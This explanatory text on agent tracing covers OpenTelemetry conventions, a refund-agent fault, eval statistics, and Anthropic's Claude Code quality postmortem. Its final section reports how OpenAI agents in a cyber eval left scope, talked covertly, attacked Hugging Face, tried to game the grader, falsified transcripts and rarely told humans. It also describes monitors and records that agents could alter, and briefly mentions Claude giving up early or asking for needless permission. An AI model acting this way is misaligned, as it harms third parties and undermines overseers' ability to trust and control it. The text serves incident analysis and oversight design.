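| Required under a condition | Error type, requested model, conversation ID | Error type, data source, provider, requested model | Error type |
| Recommended | Token counts, reason for stopping, model that replied | Server address, number of results requested | Tool name, call ID, description |
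| Opt-in | Instructions, input and output messages, tool definitions | Query, documents | Arguments, result |

All the information used to locate the fault is in the last row. With the default settings, the shop would know that `issue_refund` ran for 0.65 seconds without an error, but not how much it refunded or what led the model to call it.

Even some of the metadata is optional. A trace can satisfy the conventions without token counts, and the tool's name is only recommended, although the span's name should include it. The top-level span follows OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, which requires the agent's name and the conversation identifier only when they are available. A shop that stores its own conversation history may have to add the identifier itself. Some products are stricter. For example, the monitoring company Honeycomb requires the conversation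 identifier, agent name and operation for its view of agent runs.

A missing span is also only weak evidence that nothing happened. Applications often run tools in their own code, where automatic recording may not detect them, so OpenTelemetry encourages developers to add those spans by hand. If the shop's developers had forgotten to do this for `issue_refund`, the only sign of the refund in the trace would be a gap between two model calls.

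### Privacy, storage and diagnosis

Message content is opt-in because it is often sensitive and large. A support conversation can contain a customer's name, address and reasons for returning something, and many engineers who use a trace to investigate a slow server don't need to read it.

OpenTelemetry's default is to record no instructions, inputs or outputs. A developer can instead put them directly on the spans, which suits test systems or companies whose trace storage complies with privacy rules. For production systems with sensitive data or a lot of traffic, OpenTelemetry recommends keeping the content in separate storage and putting only a reference on the span. The shop could then let all its engineers see the timings but let only a few people open the conversations.

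Separate storage takes more work. In April 2026 the conventions still had no standard way to write the reference, so a monitoring product might not be able to follow it. The shop also has to keep the two sets of data consistent. If it deletes conversations after 30 days and traces after 90, traces more than 30 days old will refer to conversations that no longer exist.

Recording the content of every model call takes more space than storing the conversation once, because each call's input includes the earlier history. The refund run's final context, including the last reply, is 3,055 tokens long, but the inputs of its four calls add up to 9,950 tokens. At roughly four bytes a token, the invented 50-iteration Codex run would produce about 0.24 MB of distinct text but 6.9 MB of recorded input. Storing each message once and referring to it from each call would avoid most of the repetition.

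The shop could also redact the content before storing it. OpenTelemetry allows for a hook, which is code the developer writes to alter the messages before the software records them. But redaction can remove evidence too. A rule that masked every number to hide card details would also mask the $45 and the $80.

The shop could add its own attributes to the trace for the order number, item price and refund amount, and leave out the conversation. This would make the overpayment easy to find, but not its cause. Custom attributes cover only details that somebody thought to record in advance, while a full transcript can help with a fault that nobody expected.

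### The cost of keeping only some runs

Companies with a lot of traffic often store only a sample of their traces. The simplest method decides at the start of each run. If the shop keeps 5% at random, a customer who complains about a refund has a 95% chance of having no stored trace. The chance of keeping at least one of that day's 20 overpayments is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$$

The refund hasn't happened when the run starts, so the software can't use it to decide whether to sample the trace. The conventions list the fields that should be available when a span starts because they may affect that decision. For the agent span, these are the operation, provider, model, server address and port, none of which would help to pick out runs that lead to a refund.

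Tail sampling waits until a run ends before selecting whether to keep its trace. Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026) mentions a component for this in the Collector, the OpenTelemetry program that receives and forwards data. A typical rule might keep every run that was slow or contained an error, and 5% of the rest. The run with the $80 refund was not slow and contained no error, so this rule would probably discard it. A rule that keeps every run containing `issue_refund` would preserve it, but the system would still have to hold all the spans until the run ends.

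Selective sampling also distorts the statistics. Suppose 30 of 1,000 runs contain errors, and the shop keeps all of those and 5% of the others. It will store about 79 runs, and 38% of them will contain errors, compared with 3% of all runs. Anyone who estimates failure rates from the stored traces has to correct for this or count the errors before sampling.

Under OpenTelemetry's separate rules for content, a hook that a developer has set up to upload messages should run whether or not the trace is sampled, so the shop could keep a conversation even after dropping its trace. The hook would also need to save the trace identifier or order number so that someone could find the conversation later.

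### A standard still in development

The conventions had "Development" status in spring 2026, so names and requirements could still change. Version 1.40 had added the retrieval span, and 1.41 added details for streamed replies, reasoning tokens and tool definitions. In June, version 1.42.0 of OpenTelemetry's general conventions moved the generative AI part to its own repository. Datadog explains that the group no longer has to wait for the general release cycle.

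TrueFoundry (2026), which sells software for running AI systems, reports that the new repository was still marked "Development" and had no official release on 21 August. OpenTelemetry's blog posts from late October to mid-November include one about building tools with the conventions, but none announces a stable version.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* says that software that used version 1.36 or earlier should keep its old field names by default, though developers can switch to the newest ones with a setting. Two agents in one company may therefore use different names for the same field, and a dashboard that looks for the wrong name can display zero without reporting a problem. One of the November posts similarly warns that an empty dashboard can mean either that nothing happened or that the system stopped reporting. Developers can guard against this by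 running a test request with a known result and checking that it appears.

### Finding the mistake automatically

A developer can trace one wrong refund by hand, but a shop with hundreds of failed runs would like software to find the faulty step in each. Two benchmarks from 2025 showed that finding such steps was hard for the models of the time.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark built from failure logs of 127 multi-agent systems. The task is to name the agent responsible and the decisive step, meaning the earliest step that, if corrected, would have turned the failure into a success. In the refund run, that step is span 07. The best accuracy was 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step. An error often affects later steps, which can look more suspicious than the step that caused it. A reviewer of the refund run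 might blame span 08, where the money moved, and try to fix a tool that was working.

*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) contains 148 traces in which people labelled 841 errors. A model has to give both the location and the type of each error. The best model tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11%. The traces' length accounted for much of the difficulty, and some traces didn't fit in some models' context windows. The TRAIL score isn't comparable with the Who&When score, because a TRAIL trace can contain several errors, while in Who&When a model has to identify only one decisive step.

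Newer models have had mixed results on the easier task of deciding whether a transcript contains a fault at all. Some of the mistakes that Mohl and colleagues found came from missing information about the task. A model reviewing the refund trace would have the same problem without the shop's policy, because it couldn't recognise the fault without knowing that the shop refunds only the damaged item.

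An uncertain diagnosis can still be useful if the shop tests it, as HarnessBank tested the repairs that Claude proposed. If correcting the output of span 07 leads to a $45 refund, that is better evidence that span 07 caused the failure than a model's opinion is.

### From a failed run to an eval task

Once the shop understands the failure, it can turn the run into an eval task so that a later version of the agent doesn't repeat the mistake unnoticed. For the kettle, the task needs:

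- **A starting state.** The test database contains the order as it was before the refund, and the search index contains the same version of the policy.
- **A request.** The customer's message keeps the details that matter, with the name and address replaced.
- **The same agent.** The test uses the production instructions, tool definitions, model and harness settings.
- **A grader.** Code checks that the database contains one refund of $45 for the kettle, and that the agent told the customer the right amount.

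The trace may not supply all of this. For the order, it has only the fields the lookup returned, and the policy may have changed since the run. If the shop didn't record content, it will have to reconstruct the request from the order records and perhaps from the customer's complaint.

A working test database lets the new agent make different tool calls from the old one and still reach the right refund. The shop could save effort by replaying the recorded tool results instead, but that works only while the new agent makes the same calls as the old one. If it searches for "broken items" where the old agent searched for "damaged goods", the recording contains no result for that search.

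A narrower test gives the model the exact input of span 07 and checks the amount it requests next. This tests the faulty step quickly and directly, but it can't show whether a change to the agent has broken the order lookup or the policy search. The shop might use it while fixing the agent, then run the whole task before releasing the new version.

The original agent should fail the task some of the time. Otherwise the test may have left out whatever caused the mistake. If the agent makes the error in one in ten attempts, eight trials will all pass 43% of the time, since $0.9^8 \approx 0.43$. The shop would need 29 trials for a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once. The repaired agent needs to pass a similar number of trials before the results are good evidence that the repair worked.

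Testing with only one task can also encourage too narrow a fix, because an agent that always refunds the kettle would pass. The shop should add related cases, such as an order in which both items arrived broken or only the toaster did. An order for a single kettle with free delivery would be a poor addition, because its total equals the kettle's price and an agent that always refunds the total would pass.

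## Claude Code's loss of quality in March and April 2026

In spring 2026, users complained that Claude Code had become careless and forgetful, but they described different symptoms at different times. The problem was vaguer than the shop refund agent's single mistake, which a test could reproduce. On 23 April Anthropic published a postmortem, an account of what caused an incident and how staff fixed it. The postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, traces the complaints to three changes in the harness. Engineers found no fault in the models or the API.

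### Three changes to the model call

The changes affected three things that Claude Code sends with each model call: the reasoning effort, the history and the instructions.

| Dates in 2026 | Change | Models affected | Symptom | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March to 7 April | Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Claude Code seemed less intelligent | High effort again, or "xhigh" for Opus 4.7 |
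| 26 March to 10 April | Earlier reasoning deleted on every turn after an idle hour | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd tool choices, usage limits running out early | Bug fixed in version 2.1.101 |
| 16 to 20 April | Limit on the length of replies added to the system prompt | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Worse code | Limit removed in version 2.1.116 |

At higher effort the model generates more reasoning before it acts, which generally improves the result but takes longer and uses more of the customer's allowance. In February, the default for Opus 4.6 was high effort, and some users waited so long that the program seemed to have frozen. Anthropic's tests found medium effort slightly worse but much faster on most tasks, so the company made medium the default and announced the change in a dialog box.

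Many people apparently missed or ignored the announcement. When Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team discussed the change on Hacker News (as bcherny), one user replied that he had noticed the new default only after the quality "nosedived", and that he had lost perhaps a day of work. Anthropic added startup notices and a more visible effort selector, but most users stayed on medium until the company reversed the change.

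The second change began as an attempt to save tokens. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the history, so the model can refer to its reasons for earlier edits. After an idle hour, the prompt cache no longer holds the conversation, and the model has to process all of it again when the next message arrives. Cherny said on Hacker News that with 900,000 tokens of context, that message could use a significant part of a customer's allowance. The team had tried advising people to clear old conversations, then tested removing old tool results, messages or reasoning, and found that removing reasoning worked best.

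The harness should have removed it once, when the user came back. Because of a bug, it asked the API to remove it again on every later turn. Suppose a session has three turns, an idle hour and then more turns. Below, R is the reasoning from a turn and A is its tool calls and results. At the start of the sixth turn, the model would receive:

```
intended:  A1  A2  R3 A3  R4 A4  R5 A5  new message
actual:    A1  A2     A3     A4  R5 A5  new message
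```

If the model had decided in turn 4 to leave `auth.ts` alone because another program depended on it, the history would now contain neither an edit to the file nor the reason for avoiding one. If a user sent a message while a tool was running, the message started a new turn, so the model also lost its reasoning about the current task. Compaction can discard such reasons too, but it does so to free space, while this bug could discard them even when the context window had plenty of room.

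The third change was an instruction to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and most final replies to 100. Anthropic wrote it while preparing for Opus 4.7, because that model generates more text than its predecessor, which helps on hard problems but uses more tokens. The limits also applied to the two older models. Anthropic doesn't explain why they hurt the code. One plausible reason is that text between calls stays in the context, and 25 words leave little room to work out what a test failure means before choosing the next step.

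### How far the harness explains the complaints

These regressions, or changes that made Claude Code worse, would have been hard to find by testing the model alone, because a benchmark that called Opus 4.6 directly would not have used any of the altered settings. Even the deletion of reasoning came from Claude Code's requests to the API, which carried them out correctly.

Outsiders can't verify much of this account. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reports widespread speculation that Anthropic was short of computing power and had rationed it. The company acknowledged that demand had strained its infrastructure but denied degrading its models on purpose. The first change reduced the computation each customer used, and the second would have done so without its bug. A wish to save computing power would therefore be consistent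 with the technical account, though it wouldn't change how the faults worked.

The three changes also don't account for every complaint. Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, published an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code session files with 234,760 tool calls. According to LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026), she found that Claude had started editing sooner instead of reading files first, and was making more errors. TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks* adds that she ran an automatic check for Claude giving up early or asking for unnecessary permission. Violations rose from none in early March to about ten a day, which fits the timing of the lower effort setting.

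But *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, a copy of the analysis posted by benvanik (2026), dates the start of the decline to February, before any of the three changes. The analysis, which Claude wrote, links the decline to an update that month that hid the model's reasoning. Cherny replied that the update affected only the display. The files on a user's machine would lack the reasoning even though the model had generated it, so they were poor evidence of how much the model had reasoned. He also said that from 9 February Opus 4.6 had set the length of its own reasoning. The postmortem doesn't examine that change.

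Other outside measurements are hard to interpret. Nolan cites a security company's chief executive who measured a 47% drop in Claude's code quality, far more than anything Anthropic reports, but she doesn't give the method. She also cites tests by Veracode in which Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of tasks and the older Opus 4.1 in 51%. These tests compare models, so they can't show whether the harness had become worse.

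### Why the checks didn't stop the changes

Anthropic's internal evals found a small loss of quality at medium effort, the first of the three problems, but the company misjudged how much users would mind. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* is therefore too harsh on this problem when it concludes that internal evals and staff use caught none of the three.

The deletion bug got through human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, which is longer than an automated test would normally wait. Such sessions are ordinary for some users. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a blog post with the same title as the postmortem, Willison (2026) counted 11 of them open on his computer and estimated that he spent more time prompting in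 them than in recently started sessions.

Anthropic's staff also used different software from its customers. An experiment with message queues ran only on internal servers and made the bug harder to reproduce. A separate change to how reasoning was displayed suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested public builds. Finding and confirming the cause took over a week.

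Afterwards, Anthropic gave the faulty code changes to its automated reviewer. With access to the other relevant code repositories, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because the engineers already knew which changes to submit and don't report how many false alarms the reviewer raises. Anthropic also estimated that automated review would have stopped about a third of the bugs behind earlier claude.ai incidents, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*.

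The length limit passed several weeks of internal testing because the evals were too narrow to reveal the harm. Complaints were harder to sort out because the first two changes were both active from 26 March to 7 April, and the third began six days after the second was fixed. Each change affected a different set of sessions, so the overall effect looked like inconsistent quality and was at first hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback.

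### A possible warning in the cache figures

The deletion bug also caused repeated cache misses, because removing reasoning from the history changes the prompt from that point on. Anthropic believes these misses are why some customers' allowances ran out early.

The share of input tokens read from the cache (the cache hit rate) could therefore have revealed the bug, though this is an inference, as Anthropic doesn't report whether the rate changed. The team already had alerts on this rate before the bug appeared. Anthropic's *Lessons from building Claude Code*, dated 30 April, describes the alerts and says the team treats low rates as incidents, and Willison (2026) quoted the same statement on 20 February.

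An overall cache hit rate might still have hidden the problem. If resumed sessions supply 5% of input tokens and their hit rate falls from 95% to 20%, while other sessions stay at 95%, the overall rate falls only to about 91%. A chart for resumed sessions alone would show the full drop. It should leave out the first request after the break, which misses the cache anyway, and show whether later requests keep missing. An ordinary trace could supply the data if it identifies the session and counts cached and uncached input tokens separately.

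Such a chart would have shown that the prompt kept changing, but not that the agent's work had got worse. An engineer would still have had to compare successive prompts to find that reasoning was missing.

### How many trials a small decline needs

Suppose an agent's success rate falls from 80% to 77%. An eval with 80% power has an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of that size. If it tests at the 5% level, it also has a 5% chance of reporting a difference between two equally good versions. The number of independent trials needed for each version is

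$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2} = \frac{7.84\,(0.160+0.177)}{0.03^2} \approx 2{,}900$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two success rates. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% level and 80% power. With 300 trials per version, the chance of detecting the fall is only about 14%.

Giving both versions the same tasks reduces the number. Tasks that both pass or both fail contain no evidence of a difference, so only the disagreements matter. If $d$ is the share of tasks on which the results differ and $\delta$ is the fall in the success rate, the number of tasks is approximately

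$$n = \frac{7.84\,(d-\delta^2)}{\delta^2}$$

| Old version passes, new fails | Old version fails, new passes | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 18.4% | 15.4% | 2,900 |
| 8% | 5% | 1,120 |
| 4.5% | 1.5% | 515 |

Each row has a net fall of three points. In the first row, the two versions' results on a task are unrelated, so pairing gives no advantage. In practice, an easy task is usually easy for both versions, so they disagree less often. They still disagree sometimes because an agent's results vary between trials. If each version has a 50% chance of passing a task, they will disagree half the time even though they are equally good.

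Repeating a small set of tasks doesn't fully replace adding more tasks. An eval with 100 tasks and 29 trials of each produces 2,900 results, but it will miss the deletion bug unless a task includes an idle hour.

Testing the right situation helps more than adding trials. If 20% of sessions are resumed, and their success rate falls from 80% to 65%, the average over all sessions falls by three points. An eval of only resumed sessions would have to detect a 15-point fall, which takes about 135 trials per version without pairing. A test can also change the clock that the harness reads instead of waiting an hour.

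Anthropic found the effect of the length limit by ablation, removing one part of a system to measure what it contributes. It removed lines of the system prompt, as Yang and colleagues did with SWE-agent's commands, and ran a wider set of evals than it had before the release. On one of these evals, both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 had a 3% drop.

The company doesn't say how many tasks or trials it ran, whether it compared the prompts on the same tasks, or whether 3% means three percentage points. If the score fell by 3% in relative terms, from 80% to 77.6%, detecting the change with unpaired trials would take about 4,500 trials per version. The number of evals also matters, because ten independent evals at the 5% level have a 40% chance of at least one false alarm when nothing has changed. A similar drop in two models makes chance a less likely explanation, though one unusual set of tasks could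 affect both.

Anthropic removed the instruction immediately. That was sensible even on uncertain evidence, because the benefit was shorter replies and the possible harm was worse code. A full explanation would have taken far more work. Anthropic says the limit did harm in combination with other prompt changes, and removing one line at a time can miss such combinations. Testing every pair of lines in a 40-line prompt would require 780 removals, compared with 40 for single lines.

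### What other evidence could have shown

In its guide to evals, Anthropic compares them with several other sources of evidence, such as A/B tests, which give two versions to randomly chosen groups of users and compare the results. It recommends using more than one method, because each misses faults that another may catch. The table applies this comparison to the three changes. Apart from those for evals and user feedback, most of the entries are inferences about what a method could have found.

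| Evidence | Lower effort | Deleted reasoning | Length limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evals | Found a slight loss before release | Would need a session resumed after an hour | Wider evals found a 3% loss after release |
| Production monitoring | Less reasoning and shorter waits, both expected | Continued cache misses | Shorter replies, also expected |
| A/B test | Fewer completed tasks or more cancellations | Worse results in resumed sessions, if analysed separately | A clear result would probably take more than four days |
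| User feedback | Led Anthropic to reverse the change | Symptoms, and examples that helped engineers | Poor code, but hard to separate from earlier complaints |
| Transcript review | Edits made after reading fewer files | Reasoning missing from later requests | Too little explanation before a wrong step |

An A/B test would have helped most in March, when Anthropic couldn't tell a real decline from ordinary complaints. Both groups would have made the usual complaints, so Anthropic could have looked only at the difference between them. A test on a popular product can also collect thousands of sessions quickly. But those sessions don't come with correct answers to check against, so the company would have to rely on signs such as whether users kept the agent's edits. It would also have to account for many sessions coming from the same person.

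Reviewing transcripts could have revealed the deletion bug only if the transcripts recorded each request as the model received it. A log of everything the model generated would look complete because it would still contain the deleted reasoning. Laurenzo's files, by contrast, could lack reasoning that the model did receive.

User feedback led to the repairs, and Anthropic credits users who ran the `/feedback` command or posted reproducible examples. But the process was slow. The postmortem appeared seven weeks after the first change, and Nolan reports that the company's early messages implied that users were largely to blame. Feedback also works less well when nobody is watching the agent's work. A Reddit user quoted by InfoQ pointed out that in an automated pipeline, a drop in quality can go unnoticed until three tasks later.

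### Promised changes and later evidence

Anthropic promised a wider set of evals, soak periods and gradual rollouts for any change that might reduce the quality of the agent's work. In a gradual rollout, a company gives a new version to a small share of users and increases the share if nothing goes wrong. A soak period is the time spent at one stage before moving to the next. Gradual rollouts and soak periods limit how many people a fault affects, and the users still on the old version provide a comparison. But someone still has to detect the fault. If 5% of users had received the deletion bug first, Anthropic would still have needed to look at resumed sessions to notice it.

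The company also promised to:

- run evals on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and continue the ablations
- restrict instructions meant for one model to that model
- give its automated code reviewer access to more repositories
- have more staff use the exact public build
- explain product decisions through a new account on X and on GitHub.

Restricting the length limit to Opus 4.7 would have kept it from affecting the two older models. Wider use of the public build would have done less to expose the deletion bug, because the display change also hid the bug in most public command-line sessions.

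The best later evidence is *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), from July, in which Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar describe several measures that match the promises. Each model now has its own system prompt, and a named owner must approve changes to that part of the code. The team tests prompt changes on external and internal evals, and is building others for behaviour that annoys users, such as stopping after two of five parts to ask whether to continue. When a code change causes an incident, the team adds that change to the eval for its automated reviewer. Asked whether the team could be sure that a prompt change was an improvement, Wu replied, "We don't have complete confidence".

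Anthropic's employees still get new features first, so at least some staff use software that customers don't have. This helps Anthropic find faults in the features but works against the promise about public builds.

Help Net Security's *Claude.ai is about 3x faster after 3,000+ changes* (2026) describes a gradual release. During a two-week project in August, engineers put risky changes behind switches that could turn them off, and gave the riskiest to employees first. The team reports no customer-facing incidents or rollbacks. But the project was about the speed of claude.ai and the desktop app, and a slight loss of judgement in a coding agent is much harder to measure than a speed problem, which a stopwatch or a count of processor instructions can detect.

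In October, InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reported that Claude was writing roughly 90% of Claude Code's own code, and that nobody on the team kept a complete mental model of it. The deletion bug arose from the interaction between context management, the API and the model's reasoning, so a reviewer who knew only one of them could easily have missed it. Anthropic now relies more on automated review to catch such bugs, but none of these accounts gives the number of quality regressions before and after April.

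## OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face: what the records showed, and when

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity eval, OpenAI's agents left the systems they were supposed to test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. The agents wrote out what they were doing as they did it, which gave OpenAI much plainer evidence of a problem than Anthropic had during the weeks it took to trace users' complaints to three changes in Claude Code. OpenAI still didn't find out until nine days after the agents first got into Hugging Face's systems.

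The eval was ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which an agent has to exploit a particular software flaw. OpenAI ran it without some of its usual safeguards, to measure the most its models could do. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have worked alone found a way to communicate and sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

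Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that, according to Hugging Face, the agents accessed no customer content except five datasets that appeared to relate to cybersecurity benchmarks.

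### Ten weeks of warnings

According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the agents first messaged one another on 12 May, during a training run, using an improvised message board. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed an agent using the board and also saw agents reaching the internet without permission.

On 27 June a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run in which agents were again exchanging messages. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of the internal service that carried the messages. OpenAI took the service offline, fixed the faults it had found and resumed its cybersecurity evals on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the message board or understand its significance.

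The agents were inside parts of Hugging Face's production systems from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

On 19 July OpenAI received an alert about suspicious activity on its own systems. Staff investigated and on 20 July found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that it had already done so. Both companies had been investigating the same attack. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

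| Activity in 2026 | Agents acted | OpenAI discovered it | Delay | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message board in training | From 12 May | Around 26 May, by one team | 2 weeks | By 5 August |
| Administrator control of an internal service | From 26 June | 5 July | 9 days | By 5 August |
| Attack on Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 20 July | 9 days | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
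| Renewed attack on OpenAI's own systems | 13 to 19 July | 19 July | 6 days | By 5 August |

Each delay runs from the first action in its row. 5 August is the date of OpenAI's talk at Black Hat, a security conference. In the third row, the public learned of the attack before OpenAI knew that its agents had carried it out. The second row does not show an earlier opportunity, the alert of 27 June, which came only a day after the agents had gained control.

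### Storing, reviewing and acting on records

OpenAI had stored the agents' transcripts, including their raw reasoning. Stored transcripts make a later investigation possible, but a person or a program has to read them before they can be used to warn anyone.

After the incident, OpenAI used models to search the reasoning and actions from millions of past training and evaluation runs. In one training run that contributed to the research model, agents had increasingly probed parts of their environment that they had no reason to touch, and training had sometimes rewarded them for it. Unauthorised messages between agents had stayed about equally common, but their content had become more serious. OpenAI could have found these trends before July if it had reviewed the records earlier.

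To stop an agent, someone has to read its records while it is still working and have the authority to end the run. On 27 June OpenAI had an alert, a correct explanation of where the activity came from and staff on call, but it let the run continue. Better detection alone wouldn't have changed that decision. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) similarly distinguishes the signs OpenAI missed from those it failed to act on.

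OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. In a later account, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI explains that it first understood the incident mainly as a security problem and only later as a problem with how its models behaved. That may also help to explain the decision in June, because a security team that traces strange network traffic to an approved test has ordinarily found a harmless explanation.

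### Six days with 1,300 transcripts

OpenAI invited the outside investigators to its offices for two days at the end of July. They pointed out gaps in the data, and OpenAI invited them back twice in August, for six days in all. They spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and received a copy of the message board.

On the first two visits, they worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. This sample could show what the attackers did, but it left out agents that used the message board and didn't attack. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simple search for agents that had used the board. Counting shared transcripts once, the two sets contained about 1,300.

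The investigators checked how complete this collection was by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the transcript of the agent that sent each one. They concluded that the collection included the agents behind well over 95% of the activity on the board. Most transcripts had small gaps, partly because some test machines had been reset, so the collection held a bit over 90% of the activity itself.

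Many transcripts were millions of tokens long. Assuming an average of two million, the collection contains 2.6 billion tokens, or roughly two billion words. Reading it at 250 words a minute would take one person about 65 years of full-time work. OpenAI eventually let the investigators process 400 million tokens a minute, enough to run the whole collection through a model in under seven minutes.

Wijk and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. It ran as an agent, often with many sub-agents, and used about $400,000 of free API credit. It wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators could only spot-check. One reviewing agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, its summary did not make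 clear that an agent had acted deceptively.

Sol was also an awkward choice of reviewer because other instances of the same model had taken part in the attack. The investigators didn't catch it lying, but they weren't confident they would have noticed. They expect their report to contain errors they haven't found. They also think a careful person with enough time would have avoided most of Sol's mistakes, though nobody could have read this much in six days.

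They couldn't run experiments on the research model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. This limited what they could learn about causes. With access, they could have changed one condition, such as the wording of the task, and checked whether the agents still left their assigned scope.

### Motive, and whether to tell a person

Hugging Face's investigators reconstructed about 17,600 actions from their side of the attack. They believed the agents were looking for the benchmark's solutions. Adrien Carreira, one of the investigators, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI also says the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online.

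The agents' reasoning suggests a slightly different main motive. Wijk and colleagues had Sol classify 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Sol labelled 97 of them as interested in how the eval's grader worked, and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts. It labelled the grader as the main motive for around 60% and solutions for roughly 30%. These percentages are rough, because the two motives overlap and the investigators didn't have time to check the labels carefully.

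The agents' interest in the grader makes sense given what they believed. Many had concluded, often correctly, that their task was impossible. They had also worked out what answer the grader would accept. But they expected it to read their transcripts and reject an answer they had obtained by cheating, although OpenAI had no such check.

Impossible tasks seem to have contributed a good deal. OpenAI's tests include 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. A faulty task can reveal how a model behaves when there is no honest way to pass, as it did when Sol cheated in METR's time-horizon test.

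The agents often recognised that they were out of bounds. One noted that attacking outside systems was beyond the intended scope, then continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." At least one agent refused to take part, but ethical doubts rarely changed what the agents did. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined the attack.

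A search of all the transcripts found that only three to six agents, fewer than one in 200, considered telling a person, and none of them tried. According to Sol's analysis, some decided that reporting wasn't part of their task, and others saw no way to do it. Some raised their concerns on the message board instead, as if the other agents were the proper authority.

Sol may have missed some cases, but even if it found only half of them, the share would still be below 1%. This figure covers only agents that had found the message board. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and those that got stuck and stopped aren't in the collection. An eval could give every agent a tool for contacting staff and test whether they use it. Agents that didn't contact staff would then no longer have the excuse that they had no way to do so.

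### Records that agents could alter

Wijk and colleagues estimate that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts, apparently as small-scale tests.

OpenAI's report appears to contradict this. It says none of the tampering OpenAI observed affected the logs that reach its graders and monitors. The two statements may refer to different logs or different runs, but neither report explains the discrepancy. The investigators hadn't read OpenAI's report before they published their own, so they couldn't address the discrepancy.

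OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents gained extensive control of the system that stored it. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had changed the messages in any important way, but they couldn't rule it out.

A transcript is therefore not enough evidence on its own when the agent can access the system that produces it. Some evidence should come from systems the agent cannot write to, such as a network log on separate equipment or the records of the service it contacted. An investigator can then compare that evidence with the transcript. If the transcript shows the agent waiting while the network log shows it sending data, at least one record is wrong. For the shop with the broken kettle, the payments database can serve as the separate record, provided the agent can request refunds but can't edit the list of payments.

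Independent records also connected the two companies' investigations. Credentials in the agents' stored files matched ones that Hugging Face had revoked, and Hugging Face had separately recorded the name of an OpenAI server. Both companies could therefore conclude that OpenAI's agents were responsible without relying on the agents' own account.

Independent storage can preserve a record of what an agent did, but usually not why it did it. Hugging Face's logs showed which datasets the agents opened, but the evidence that they were interested in the grader came almost entirely from the agents' reasoning and messages.

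### OpenAI's plan to monitor reasoning

OpenAI already used models to monitor the reasoning of its internal coding agents, but had paid less attention to research runs such as this eval. It now aims to monitor every run in which a model has tools. The monitors check reasoning and actions for signs of deception, cheating, sabotage and attempts to bypass security.

OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor identifies a problem. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the run. The company is also working on software that would end an evaluation if nobody responds.

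False alarms will affect how well this monitoring works. If a monitor read 20,000 runs a day and wrongly sent a severe alert for one in 1,000, staff would receive 20 false pages a day. At 30 minutes each, dismissing them would take ten hours. Permission prompts in Claude Code showed how people respond to frequent requests that are nearly always harmless. A monitor that sends fewer alerts would interrupt staff less but miss more real cases. OpenAI's report gives no false-alarm rate.

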